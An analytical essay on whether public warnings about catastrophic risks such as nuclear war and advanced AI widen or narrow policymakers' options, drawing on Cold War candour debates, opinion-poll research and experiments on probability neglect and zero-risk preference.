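# How public communication about catastrophic risk affects policymakers' room to manoeuvre

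## What the question is and the terms it needs

Public communication about catastrophic risk is what governments, scientists, companies and campaigners tell a population about dangers that could kill very large numbers of people, such as nuclear war, pandemics and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Elected officials need public support for whatever they do about these dangers, and that support depends partly on what people have heard. Suppose a cabinet believes advanced AI systems could cause a disaster. If voters will accept partial measures, ministers can require companies to report accidents, license the largest systems, halt some work until inspectors are ready or forbid it altogether, and they can switch between these measures as they learn more. If voters will accept only a complete ban or no interference at all, the cabinet must choose between those two, and if the legislature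 rejects the ban, it can only leave the companies alone.

Since the first years of the atomic bomb, officials and scientists have disagreed about whether frank warnings make voters more willing or less willing to accept partial measures. Part of the disagreement is about psychology, and part comes from using a few terms loosely.

A *catastrophic risk* is the possibility, however remote, of harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of a society or human extinction. A policymaker's *room to manoeuvre* is the set of policies that he or she could adopt and keep without losing the support needed to govern. The set excludes measures that a government could force through but that voters would throw out, along with the government, at the next election.

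An *absolute policy* has no degrees or exceptions, like a law that forbids driving with any alcohol in the blood. A *flexible policy* is one that officials can set at different levels, make conditional or revise as the evidence changes. A speed limit, for example, can be lower outside a school, apply only at certain hours and go up when engineers rebuild the road. Either kind of policy can be good or bad. A zero limit on alcohol may be excellent policy, and a flexible rule may be so loose that it does nothing. An absolute policy can also be lax, such as a promise never to regulate an industry, and a flexible one can be strict, such as a very low speed limit.

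Actual proposals often mix the two. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would ban superintelligence (an AI system that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks), pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department to oversee it, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Sanders argued for it in all-or-nothing terms, saying that someone racing towards a cliff does not "just ease up on the gas pedal" but hits the brakes (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, 2026). The bill's ban on superintelligence is permanent, but its pause would end once the new department was fully staffed and had set its safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). The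 pause would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that the department's secretary would adjust every year. A citizen who tells a pollster that she supports "the AI ban" could mean either the ban or the pause.

The bill had not become law by November 2026, and voters are only one reason such a bill may fail. The Standard also noted that the Trump administration had ruled out mandatory licensing of new models before release. That position limits the room to manoeuvre of a member of Congress who favours licences, and opinion polls would not show this limit.

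### From a warning to a policy

A warning that affects policy through the public does so in steps. First, somebody issues the warning. People then form an idea of how bad the outcome would be, how likely it is and whether anyone can do anything about it, and this idea may be quite different from what the speaker meant. Based on that idea, they may demand an absolute policy, a flexible one or nothing. Some people may panic, which means that fear drives them to flee or protect themselves in other ways that disregard others and make the danger worse. Finally, policymakers learn of the demands and find that they can do more than before, or less, or different things.

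Panic can arise along this chain but is not a necessary step in it, and most people may never panic. Sanders's argument for a ban is reasoned, whatever its merits, while someone who panic-buys at the supermarket may have no view about policy. Evidence that people stayed calm therefore does not establish what they demanded, nor does a drastic demand show that they panicked.

The chain from warning to policy can break at any link. It can break between the warning and the public's understanding of it. In the Panel on the Human Effects of Nuclear Weapons Development's *Report to the President and the National Security Council* (1956), advisers to the Eisenhower administration concluded that the government had made the pertinent information about nuclear attack available but had failed to convey it. The chain can also break between public demand and policy. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*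 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cited an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Voters had demanded that Congress act on AI without specifying how. It was unclear what policy would follow, and some of the winning Democrats were lobbying against a special House committee on AI to protect their own committees' territory.

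Policymakers also influence public opinion, and someone in a government may have planted a public demand that appears to bind it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the American attempt after 1945 to put atomic energy under international control, describes officials who watched public opinion nervously while working to shape it. General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime project that built the bomb, may have been the confidential source for sensational newspaper stories about Soviet spies in February 1946. The stories raised support for a bill to give the military control of atomic energy.

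### Three claims about what information does

Three claims about this chain compete, and they are easy to run together.

The *ignorance claim* is that people who lack information panic and favour all-or-nothing measures. It goes back to American debates about nuclear weapons, and it still has defenders. Zaidi and Dafoe, for example, write that the public panicked about security more easily during the 1946 spy scare because it lacked fuller information.

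According to the *vividness claim*, information itself does harm when it is presented in a way that stirs strong feeling. In an influential statement of this claim, *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argued that when a risk triggers strong emotions, people tend to disregard its small probability. He drew on experiments with electric shocks and arsenic, and on public reactions to toxic waste dumps and anthrax. Someone who considers only how bad an outcome would be has little reason to prefer a measure that halves its likelihood. Sunstein concluded that governments need institutions to restrain policies based on unfounded fears.

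The *candour claim* is that information makes people more willing to accept intermediate measures. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer held something close to it. In *Atomic Weapons and American Policy* (1953), he complained that the United States lacked the freedom of action it needed, even the freedom to negotiate if the chance arose, and he listed official candour first among his remedies. He thought a responsibly informed public would give the country "a new freedom to face" its hard problems. He knew the objection that the facts might produce despair or an appetite for preventive war (attacking first, before the enemy grows stronger). He replied that a country afraid of its own people cannot survive in any real sense, which is more a statement of political principle than a prediction about what those people would do.

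Four years later, the quarrel took an unusually plain form inside the US government. In *Human Effects of Nuclear Weapons Development*, Lay (1957) sent the members of the National Security Council a report by the federal civil defence chief on whether to educate the public about nuclear war. The council's planners feared apathy or hysteria, and growing support for preventive war or for peace at any price. The civil defence chief answered that fears grow more easily around matters people understand poorly, but he conceded that the extent of any bad effects was "a matter of judgment and opinion" until the public discussions had taken place. Neither side had tested its view. None of the three claims predicts the apathy that the planners feared.

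The ignorance claim and the vividness claim can both be true, because one concerns how much people know and the other concerns the form in which they learn it. Someone who knows about nuclear weapons only from a rumour and a photograph of a burnt city is both ignorant and vividly informed. Oppenheimer wanted the government to publish rough but authoritative numbers on how many weapons there were, what they would do and how fast the totals were changing. He and Sunstein were both right if dry numbers steady people and lurid pictures unsettle them.

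The candour claim also does not follow from the ignorance claim. Facts might calm people but leave them as firmly in favour of a total ban as before, perhaps with better reasons. Ignorance also might not produce extreme demands. Oppenheimer himself thought that secrecy had left the country with no public opinion on atomic weapons, because responsible people do not offer opinions when they believe that someone else knows the truth and they do not.

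### What would count as evidence

A researcher could test the claim that ignorance pushes people towards extreme policies by giving some people plain facts about a danger and withholding them from others. Everyone would then choose from the same list of policies, running from no action through several partial measures to a ban. The claim gains support if the people without the facts mostly choose one of the two extremes, and loses support if they choose the middle or don't care enough to answer, as Oppenheimer would have expected.

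Testing the vividness claim requires a different comparison, in which everyone receives the same facts and the same stated probability, and only the imagery varies. The claim would be supported if the vivid version made people indifferent to the odds and more inclined to remove the risk entirely. It would be weakened if the vivid version only made them want more of every measure, including partial ones. The shock and arsenic experiments come fairly close to this design in how they treat the odds, but they measure what people would pay to avoid harm to themselves, which is different from voting for a ban.

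Testing the candour claim requires a baseline. In September 2026 a poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow the development of AI but not to stop it. This counts against the view that years of public warnings must drive an electorate to extremes. It does not establish the candour claim, because the poll did not measure what the same people would have wanted had they heard no warnings, and they might have been even more moderate.

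Even a perfect study of one of these kinds would cover only part of the chain. Polls can measure the public's understanding and demands at a given moment. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll that measured understanding, in which 33% of Americans said the growth of AI carried a high risk of human extinction. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from the same month in which 64% said AI was developing too fast. That opinion is nearer to a demand but doesn't specify a policy. Neither figure shows what caused the opinion or whether any official acted on it.

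Survey answers also depend heavily on the question asked. Zaidi and Dafoe report that in October 1945 only 17% of Americans supported international control of the bomb through the United Nations Security Council, while 67% wanted the great powers and other countries to agree never to use atomic bombs in war. One could cite the first number to show that the public rejected a workable international scheme and the second to show that it wanted an absolute one. In surveys from that September, about 70% did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought that the United States could not keep it for long.

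Experiments and before-and-after studies give better evidence about causes, but usually only for the first steps between communication and policy. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk and discussion about whether AI could destroy humanity. The audience's median estimate of that risk, if developers of advanced AI went ahead unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and the people who already knew the subject well changed their estimates least. Afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. So a warning can change understanding within an evening, at least among people who chose to attend and whose median estimate was already 50%. But someone who calls the risk a global priority may want a ban, a treaty or a research budget, so the result doesn't show whether the audience wanted absolute or flexible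 measures.

Only historical cases cover the whole chain, through to the policymaker who finds an option closed. But each case happened only once, with much else going on. American support for international control fell in early 1946, when the spy stories broke, but the Soviet Union was also looking less and less like an ally, and no one can test whether support would have fallen without the news coverage. History is also the main source on panic, because panic is behaviour and a questionnaire can record only what people say they would do.

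### When fewer options are better

Losing options harms a government's decisions only if some of those options were worth choosing. The cabinet that worries about AI is again an example. Without pressure from voters, it may well do nothing, since precautions cost money now and the disaster may never come. If voters will not forgive inaction, the cabinet can no longer choose to do nothing, but it can still choose reporting rules, licences, pauses or bans. It has less room to manoeuvre, but the public is safer if the danger is real.

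Sunstein's work on neglected probabilities supports the gloomier view of public alarm, but in *Worst-Case Scenarios* he treats underreaction as no less serious a problem than overreaction. He also observes that people are far more likely to protect themselves when somebody reminds them of cases that went wrong. The habit of focusing on the outcome and forgetting the odds can therefore lead a government to address a risk it had neglected, as well as to overreact.

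The Panel on the Human Effects of Nuclear Weapons Development expected information to both widen and narrow leaders' choices. It thought public involvement would help them pursue policies to preserve democratic values, while greater awareness of nuclear weapons' effects would tend to restrain them from starting a general war. Most people would welcome that restraint. But a US Joint Chiefs of Staff report that Zaidi and Dafoe quote warned of danger if democratic peoples learned the horrors of future wars while the populations of police states remained unaware. A constraint on only one side may leave that side worse off, even when everyone would gain from a constraint on both.

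American public opinion in the 1940s restricted policymakers' options, with good and bad effects. Officials never fully explored an "atomic league", an alternative to international control that emphasised preventive war, because such a war was unpopular. But domestic pressure also led President Truman to commit the United States to the principle of international control in late 1945, before his secretary of state had tried to get anything from Moscow in exchange. Even a wholehearted supporter of international control could regret the timing, since the United States gave up a bargaining counter.

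## The Cold War argument that the public swings between extremes

In the American opinion polls of autumn 1945, the public could seem undecided about the atomic bomb. Most people wanted to keep its secret but expected to lose it, and far more supported promising never to use the bomb in war than putting it under UN Security Council control. In a 1947 poll that Zaidi and Dafoe cite, a majority thought that atomic bombs made war less likely, yet were willing to start an atomic war.

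These answers contradict one another less than they seem to. Someone can reasonably refuse to hand over a secret that other countries will discover anyway, because a few years' delay is worth having. The same person can want a promise not to use the bomb without trusting the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The polls also do not show opinion swinging between extremes, which would require very different answers to the same question asked repeatedly.

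The public was often wrong about the facts, but so were people with access to secrets. In October 1947 about 60% of Americans thought the Soviet Union was making atomic bombs in quantity, two years before its first test. General Groves, the best-informed expert, was about as wrong in the other direction. In January 1946 military planners drew up a list of Soviet targets that would require 196 atomic bombs, counting reserves, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year.

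Secrecy also hid how many people an atomic war would kill. Groves shocked the audience at a public hearing in 1945 by saying that such a war would "only" cause 40 million American casualties. Like the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the officials who drafted the 1948 policy on atomic warfare saw advantages in an uninformed public. They avoided the question of who would use the bomb first so as not to upset public opinion. By the early 1950s, some government advisers had decided that keeping the public uninformed was more dangerous than informing it.

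### Oppenheimer's panel and Operation Candor

In April 1952 the State Department set up a panel on disarmament, which elected Oppenheimer chairman. The panel reported in January 1953 that the Soviet Union would probably one day have "enough" bombs to destroy American civilisation, however many the United States had. As the historian Chernus explains in *Candor And Korea*, the panel expected the government to need new policies constantly as events changed, so it called flexibility, or "freedom of action", the first basic requirement. The government could not keep changing course, or raise taxes to pay for it, unless voters understood why. The panel thought voters were very far from understanding, and wrote that the present danger was "not of hysteria but of complacency".

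*An Account of the Report of the State Department's Disarmament Panel*, a Substack post by johnw, gives more detail on what the panel wanted people to know: the Soviet Union might have a thousand bombs within a few years and five thousand a few years after that, and each side would soon be able to do terrible damage to the other, regardless of which had more bombs. The panel did not want to publish technical secrets about bomb-making. It wanted to inform members of Congress and responsible officials at least as much as the public, and it wanted the president to deliver the facts because, until then, the warnings had come mainly from scientists.

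The panel also considered that candour might frighten Americans into demanding an attack on the Soviet Union before it had thermonuclear bombs. It recommended research into defending the continent against air attack, and johnw links this to the earlier concern, because people who thought they had some protection might be less inclined to call for a first strike.

Oppenheimer made the case publicly that July, in an article that had to describe the arms race "without revealing anything". He asked his readers to remember the hostility and power of the Soviet Union, the weakness of America's allies and the growing peril of the atom. He wrote that the problem was easy for anyone who forgot either the atom or the Soviet Union, and hard only for people who remembered everything. He did not spell out the easy answers, but someone who forgets what the bombs can do will want to build more of them and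 stay ahead, while someone who forgets Soviet hostility will want to disarm. This explains how ignorance could lead to extreme policies better than the usual claim that ignorant people panic. On this account, people may calmly favour an extreme policy because they have overlooked a fact that counts against it.

Oppenheimer's examples of ignorance came from the top of the government. A former president had publicly doubted the evidence that the Soviet Union had the bomb. A senior air defence officer had said that American policy was to protect the country's striking force but not really the country. Oppenheimer blamed such "follies" on secrecy, because even people who knew the facts could find nobody to discuss them with.

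He said that every responsible group with which he had candidly discussed the prospects, whether scientists, officials or citizens, had come away anxious and sombre. He did not record what policies they then favoured, and they were hardly a cross-section of the public. He answered the fear that candour would lead to despair or preventive war by arguing that until Americans had "looked this tiger in the eye" they risked backing into it.

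The Eisenhower administration adopted the recommendation but changed its purpose. In May 1953, a committee of the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president on defence and foreign policy, endorsed "an affirmative policy of candor". According to Chernus, the committee wanted candour to win public support for what the government had to do. It worried that too much public fear would lead to too much military spending, and too little fear to too little spending, so it looked for a middle path that would "safeguard against extreme public reactions". It also wanted the public to believe that atomic weapons differed from other weapons only in degree, because this would give the government "greater freedom of action" with its military strength.

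Oppenheimer had used the same phrase to mean the freedom to ask whether American plans for using the bomb were right, and to negotiate if a chance arose. But the administration had decided against any serious initiative on disarmament, and it wanted a public that would tolerate using the bomb. A campaign to warn the public could give policymakers more freedom to use nuclear weapons without giving them more freedom to negotiate about them.

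Historians disagree about the purpose of Operation Candor. *Drafting the Speech that Would Initiate Operation Candor* presents it as an attempt to inform Americans about the arms race, distinct from psychological strategy. Chernus calls it a kind of psychological warfare on the home front, and the documents he quotes support him. James Lambie, who headed the project, told the White House that "candidness is a mere tool" and that the operation was largely inspirational. The president could not explain the campaign's goals in public because doing so risked arousing too much fear.

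The Eisenhower Foundation's *Operation Candor Plan to Educate Americans About the Soviet Threat* (1953) describes a July plan for six fifteen-minute programmes on radio and television. The speakers would include the president, the secretary of state and FBI director J. Edgar Hoover. They would cover the nature of communism, Soviet strength, America's alliances and the duties of citizens, and the president would end by asking people to support civil defence, buy savings bonds and give blood. Operation Candor eventually led to Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech at the end of the year. We can't judge Oppenheimer's theory by this result, because the administration had planned a different campaign from the one his panel wanted.

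### The quarrel over discussion groups

Three years later another group of advisers, the Panel on the Human Effects of Nuclear Weapons Development, considered what would happen if a nuclear attack caused some 50 million American casualties. The panel concluded that unless the government prepared people far better, an attack on that scale would endanger support for the government and the war effort, and might well cause "national disintegration". Survivors would be "psychologically overwhelmed" because they had never absorbed the available information.

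The Panel's remedy was to involve citizens in the subject, chiefly through group discussions. It wanted people to consider the stark estimates of post-attack chaos alongside everything else that bore on national security. The civil defence chief, whose report Lay circulated to the Council in June 1957, worked out the intended topics from a transcript of the Panel's discussions. They included the country's basic freedoms, the Soviet threat, alliances, disarmament, the United Nations and the effects of nuclear weapons.

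The NSC's Planning Board, the officials who prepared papers for the Council, raised several objections in January 1957. The Panel had acknowledged that its programme might produce some bad reactions, but expected them to be temporary or confined to a minority. The Board thought the reactions it feared might be much more widespread. The civil defence chief replied that people were going to discuss nuclear weapons whatever the government did. He thought the results would be dangerous only if the participants lacked information or somebody with a point of view to sell ran the discussions.

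The two sides could have partly settled this. The Panel was unanimous, but it had suggested testing its judgments systematically while the programme ran, and noted that the tools for doing so already existed. Sociologists can also study actual disasters to see whether people become hysterical when they learn of a danger.

The Board made a stronger argument when it asked what people could do with the information. Discussion alone would do little to reduce the physical destruction of an attack, and the existing civil defence programme was too limited and changeable to reassure anyone. Even under a good programme, individuals could do only a limited amount. The Board therefore wanted the government to commit to stronger civil defence before frightening people.

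In reply, the civil defence chief pointed to fallout, the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion spreads over a wide area. People who knew how to shelter from it and remove it could survive, and in a large attack this knowledge might make a difference for millions. He cited the crew of a Japanese fishing boat that fallout had reached in March 1954. One man reportedly kept a bag of the ash under his pillow as a souvenir. The civil defence chief thought the crew would probably have escaped serious harm had they recognised the ash as radioactive and washed it overboard at once. This is a good reply for people well away from the explosion. He conceded that knowledge would save far fewer from blast and heat. He also rejected the Board's order of events, because people in a democracy would have to understand the danger before they would support a bigger civil defence programme.

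The Board also worried about telling people fairly suddenly that their situation was far worse than they had realised. The president would have to explain why he was telling them now. A quiet campaign might achieve nothing, and it might not stay quiet. The civil defence chief thought a campaign might calm people, because recent congressional hearings on radiation had spread misinformation and made the prospect look worse than it was. Oppenheimer, by contrast, expected the truth to make people sombre. An argument for candour that relies on the facts being reassuring fails when they are bad. Oppenheimer's argument can still hold in that case, but he has to show that anxious people will choose sensibly.

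One of the Board's objections was about how foreign governments, rather than Americans, would react. Other countries might infer that the United States had suddenly become afraid of a Soviet attack, and Moscow might infer that the United States was planning to strike first and was preparing its population for the retaliation. The civil defence chief agreed that an overdramatic launch could send the wrong signal, but thought that American weapons programmes and the national civil defence drills were far more likely to alarm the Soviet Union than citizens' discussion groups were.

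He defended free discussion strongly but recommended a rather timid version of it. Private organisations would run the groups, which would spend most of their time on subjects other than the effects of nuclear weapons. The government would supply unclassified information and avoid any dramatic national launch. His model was an existing Foreign Policy Association programme, which in 1957 held discussions in more than 200 communities, with 152 groups meeting at once in Baltimore. The new groups would form around people who were already interested, which would have made bad reactions less likely but would also have missed most of the people the Panel expected an attack to overwhelm.

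### Kahn on the belief that everyone will die

Herman Kahn, a strategist who founded the Hudson Institute, argued for much less timidity. His book *On Thermonuclear War* sold 30,000 copies after it appeared in 1960, according to *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of his writings (Wohlstetter, 2010). Many critics thought he should not have written it. *In Defense of Thinking* (Kahn, 1962) answered them with an argument about what happens when people refuse to consider a danger in detail.

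Kahn thought that governments and citizens should face the possibility of nuclear war, but not "assume the worst is inevitable". That assumption, he wrote, led to defeatism, inadequate preparations and pressure for "either preventive war or undue accommodation". He stated this in only a sentence or two, so the reasoning given here is a reconstruction. If a war would certainly kill everyone, nobody has any reason to build shelters. If the existing arms race will certainly end in such a war, almost any way out of it is an improvement, including very dangerous ones.

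Suppose that a surprise attack on the Soviet Union would leave the United States with a 50% chance of survival. Someone who is sure that the arms race will destroy the country should find this attractive. Someone who puts that danger at 5% should be appalled, since the attack would multiply the risk by ten, apart from the Soviet citizens it would kill. The same certainty of doom also makes surrender attractive, if living under Soviet domination is better than dying. Two people who share this belief could therefore demand opposite policies.

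In Kahn's account, people draw sensible conclusions from an estimate that is too high, and nobody has to panic. A better estimate should therefore change their minds. This makes the problem easier to fix than the one Sunstein later described, in which people with strong feelings pay little attention to the odds, so a better estimate should do little. Kahn did think that emotion played a part, however. He suspected that many people liked to believe in certain annihilation because it gave them a simple choice between good and evil and spared them from weighing one risk against another.

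Kahn believed that the public could learn to distinguish degrees of catastrophe. According to Wohlstetter, Kahn thought that Americans in the early 1950s had trouble distinguishing a war that killed 2 million people from one that killed 100 million, but could do so by the end of the decade. If he was right, years of grim public discussion had made people better at judging how bad a war would be. Wohlstetter cites no survey in support, and Kahn may mostly have been noticing a change in the people he talked to.

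Kahn also argued against the view that experts should discuss nuclear war only in secret. One critic had compared the subject to the dilemma of a parent who can save only one of two children from a burning building. In the critic's view, agonising over the choice beforehand would not help, and doing it in front of the children would be worse. Kahn answered that a country's options in a nuclear crisis, unlike the parent's, depend heavily on how it has prepared. He thought the public should be informed because it would directly or indirectly decide what preparations to make, and because outsiders might have ideas that officials had missed. He accepted that some technical details had to stay secret, but thought unclassified sources were good enough for most of the hard questions. Still, he wrote that he did not "know for sure" that the objections to public discussion were wrong.

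He wanted more information and less emotion. He pointed out that we do not show a surgeon pictures of the patient's children during an operation, and he thought people analysing nuclear war deserved the same consideration. He could therefore accept both the ignorance claim, that people go to extremes when they know too little, and much of the vividness claim. In *The Legacy of Hiroshima*, the physicist Edward Teller (1962) leaned more towards the vividness claim. He complained that Americans thought all-out war would end mankind and that abolishing nuclear weapons was the way to avoid it. He wrote that they had lost their sense of proportion because the display of their own power at Hiroshima had frightened them.

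Both sides in these disputes feared similar outcomes. Oppenheimer wrote of despair and preventive war. The Planning Board wrote of apathy, hysteria, preventive war and peace at any price, and Kahn wrote of defeatism, preventive war and undue accommodation. But the Board feared that information would push people towards these extremes, while Oppenheimer, the civil defence chief and Kahn thought people were more likely to reach them without it.

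I would not put much weight on the agreement as evidence of how the public behaved, because each man tended to place the sensible middle near his own policy.

An official who complains that the public goes to extremes may mean only that it does not support him. Teller saw abolishing nuclear weapons as a loss of proportion, and his own moderate position was that the country should be fully prepared to exploit nuclear explosives. The NSC committee's middle path included the military budget that the administration wanted.

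Kahn thought that leaders, like ordinary people, were liable to drastic choices. In a passage that Wohlstetter reproduces, he warned against making Soviet leaders so anxious that they concluded "better a fearful end than an endless fear". He also called Western governments' capacity for wishful thinking about military matters almost limitless.

### Unstable moods and the evidence against them

While officials argued about candour, scholars were developing a more general theory of why the public could not be trusted with foreign policy. In *The American People and Foreign Policy* (1950), the political scientist Gabriel Almond argued that most Americans had moods about foreign affairs and few settled opinions. He thought they ignored the rest of the world until a crisis frightened them, then overreacted, and lost interest when it passed. He drew partly on polls that asked people to name the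 country's most important problem. The share who named a foreign problem rose and fell steeply.

Those polls are weak evidence for his theory. They let a person give only one answer, which shows what is on her mind. She may name the cold war one year and inflation the next without changing her views on the cold war. A pollster has to ask her about a policy to find out whether her view of it has changed.

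The journalist Walter Lippmann made a harsher complaint in *Essays in the Public Philosophy* (1955). He thought that mass opinion had acted as a veto on governments at critical moments, making them too pacifist in peacetime and too warlike once they were fighting. Readers often pair him with Almond, but Almond thought the public's mood changed too easily, whereas Lippmann thought public opinion was too slow to change when circumstances did. Either fault would restrict policymakers. A government might lose support for a treaty before it came into force if Almond was right, or never get that support if Lippmann was.

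The Vietnam War led many scholars to re-examine this view, and by 1992 they had far more polling data than Almond had. Ole Holsti reviewed their work that year in *Public Opinion and Foreign Policy*. He described a postwar consensus that public opinion was volatile, lacked any coherent structure and had little effect on policy, and found that later research had challenged all three claims.

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro's *The Rational Public* (1992) provided the largest body of evidence on volatility. They collected more than a thousand policy questions that pollsters had asked Americans in identical words at least twice since the 1930s, which allowed a comparison that the polls of 1945 did not. On more than half of the questions, opinion did not change significantly between surveys. Where it did change, it usually moved in an understandable direction after events or new information.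 Abrupt changes were more common on foreign policy than on domestic policy, but Page and Shapiro attributed this to the suddenness of foreign events. They also thought that governments could mislead the public, especially about foreign affairs, where officials control much of the information.

Their results are about the public as a whole. Individuals may answer carelessly and change their answers between surveys, but if their errors run in all directions, they largely cancel out in the total. The total is what matters to a policymaker who needs to know how much support a measure will have next year.

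Stable opinions can still be extreme, however. Someone who has wanted to abolish nuclear weapons since 1945 would give a government no more room for a partial agreement than someone who took up the cause last week. Page and Shapiro's evidence therefore counts heavily against Almond's view that the public's mood is changeable, but much less against the fear that people prefer all-or-nothing policies.

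Bruce Jentleson's *The Pretty Prudent Public* (1992) bears more directly on that fear. It compares American support for using military force in several conflicts in the 1980s and in the Gulf War of 1990 to 1991. Jentleson found that support depended largely on the purpose. Americans were more willing to use force to restrain a country that was attacking others than to change another country's government. A public that thinks in absolutes would probably support force in nearly all of these conflicts or in almost none. Americans made the kind of distinction Kahn wanted, although they had little reason in any of these conflicts to expect the destruction of their own cities.

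## Why people may demand that a risk be removed entirely

In experiments that ask people to imagine harm to themselves, psychologists have found several reasons why someone might insist on removing a danger completely, even when a partial measure would cost less and do nearly as much. Most of these experiments concern small harms, such as electric shocks and the side effects of drugs, so applying the results to nuclear war or pandemics takes some extrapolation.

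### Fear and the odds

Sunstein calls the habit of disregarding the odds of a frightening outcome "probability neglect". *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001) reports the best-known experiment on it. Some participants imagined an experiment with a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and others imagined a chance of losing $20. They then said what they would pay to avoid the risk. The median payment to avoid the loss rose from $1 when the chance was 1% to $18 when it was 99%, while the median payment to avoid the shock rose only from $7 to $10.

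Going by these payments, a safety device that cut the chance of the shock from 99% to 1% would be worth only $3, while a second device that removed the remaining 1% would be worth $7. For the $20 loss, the first device would be worth $17 and the second $1. The payments came from different people, so nobody made this comparison, but it shows how neglecting the odds can turn into a demand for complete safety. If a small chance of something frightening feels almost as bad as near certainty, only removing the risk entirely brings much relief.

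Sunstein tried to reproduce the effect by asking 83 law students what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either one in a million or one in 100,000, and half the students read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful. The tenfold higher risk raised the average amount from $71 to $194 among students who read the plain description, and from $133 to $241 among those who read the gruesome one. The proportional increase was smaller with the gruesome description, as he had predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant.

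The students were not very sensitive to the odds in either version, and fear may have little to do with that. Most people don't know how to price a one-in-a-million risk. Sunstein cites an insurance study in which people offered the same average premium whether the chance of loss was one in 100,000 or one in ten million.

A better test of the role of emotion compares the same person's choices about frightening and less frightening outcomes. In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014), 40 students said how much they would pay to avoid side effects such as memory loss, insomnia and fever. They then chose between pairs of drugs, each with some chance of a side effect, and between pairs of gambles with the same odds, in which they stood to lose the amounts they had named. Their choices between drugs differed from their choices between the matching gambles 46% of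 the time. Some of that is surely ordinary inconsistency, since people often answer the same question differently the second time. But by fitting models to the choices, Pachur and colleagues found that people more often ignored the odds and compared only the bad outcomes when choosing between drugs than when choosing between gambles.

A voter who ignores how likely a disaster is (probability neglect) will favour a ban if she believes it makes the disaster impossible. If she thinks the disaster could still happen under the ban, probability neglect gives her no reason to prefer the ban to a weaker rule or to no rule.

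Sorting dangers into safe and unsafe can also lead people to dismiss a danger. In experiments on insurance against rare losses, people tended to pay almost nothing when the chance of a loss was below some threshold, and far more than the expected loss when it was above. In another study that Sunstein cites, 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt after hearing that the chance of dying was 0.00000025 per trip. Someone who thinks this way may go straight from ignoring a danger to wanting it removed entirely.

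Sunstein was mainly concerned with the effect on law. Frightened voters ask for regulation, and a responsive government may supply it without considering how likely the harm is. He thought American courts had begun to resist this, though they had no name for it. In 1980 the Supreme Court rejected the workplace safety agency's argument that it could regulate benzene simply because the chemical caused cancer. The agency had to show a significant risk, and the court suggested that a one in a billion chance of cancer would not qualify, while one in a thousand might. A federal appeals court later threw out a broad ban on asbestos products. The government itself had estimated that banning asbestos pipe would save three lives over thirteen years, at a cost of at least $128 million.

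Rulings like these take away an official's power to ban something just because it is frightening. They also protect an official who wants to resist public demand for a ban, because she can say the courts would strike it down.

### Why the last few per cent count for more

People can prefer complete removal even when they know the odds and pay attention to them. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect theory*, argued that people choose as if low probabilities were higher than they are. In Tversky and Kahneman (1992), *Advances in Prospect Theory*, they gave a formula for the decision weight of an outcome, meaning how heavily it counts in a choice when its probability is p:

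w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

The number g measures how far the weight someone gives an outcome departs from its probability. If g is 1, the two are equal. For losses, Tversky and Kahneman estimated a typical g of 0.69, which gives a 10% chance of loss a weight of about 0.17, a 5% chance a weight of about 0.11, and a zero chance a weight of zero.

Cutting a risk from 10% to 5% reduces its decision weight (how heavily it counts in people's choices) by about 0.06, while cutting it from 5% to 0 reduces that weight by about 0.11. The two cuts prevent the same amount of harm on average, but the second feels nearly twice as valuable.

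Suppose two dangers would be equally bad, with a 10% chance of one and a 5% chance of the other, and a government can afford either to cut the first to 2% or to eliminate the second. The first option lowers the probability by eight percentage points and the second by only five. But under prospect theory's formula for how people weigh the probability of a loss, the first option reduces that weight by 0.108 and the second by 0.111, so someone whose choices follow the formula will slightly prefer the second. People can have this zero-risk preference without panicking or misunderstanding the numbers.

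The estimate of 0.69 comes from choices about money. Rottenstreich and Hsee argued that outcomes that stir strong feelings bend the curve further, making people respond even more to the difference between some risk and none, and less to differences between intermediate probabilities. If g fell to 0.5, for example, the cut from 5% to 0 would remove almost four times as much weight as the cut from 10% to 5%.

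In *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*, Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993) looked for a preference for removing a risk entirely in a postal survey of American legislators, judges, company executives, economists, environmentalists and hazardous-waste experts. One question described leaking landfills that caused eight cases of cancer a year in a large city and four in a smaller one. Respondents ranked three clean-up plans. Two would prevent six cases in total but leave some cancer in both cities. The third would clean up the smaller city's landfill completely, and would prevent six cases in total in one version of the question and five in the other.

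When the complete clean-up was as good as the alternatives, 18% of respondents ranked it first. When it prevented less cancer than the alternatives, 11% ranked it first and 42% did not rank it last. Baron and colleagues counted this 42% as showing a zero-risk bias, but the 11% is a better guide to how many would have chosen the complete clean-up, because people who ranked it second still preferred a plan that prevented more cancer. The survey shows that some people prefer to remove a risk entirely, but in this case most would give up the complete clean-up to prevent one more cancer a year.

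### Dread and forbidden trades

Respondents also wanted clean-ups for reasons that had little to do with the amount of risk. In another question, a company had illegally dumped waste at a remote site where it could harm nobody. For the same money, the company could instead clean up a dangerous dump that a defunct firm had left beside a growing town. About 51% preferred to make the company clean up its own harmless waste. Presumably they wanted it to answer for what it had done, and knowing the odds of cancer would not change that.

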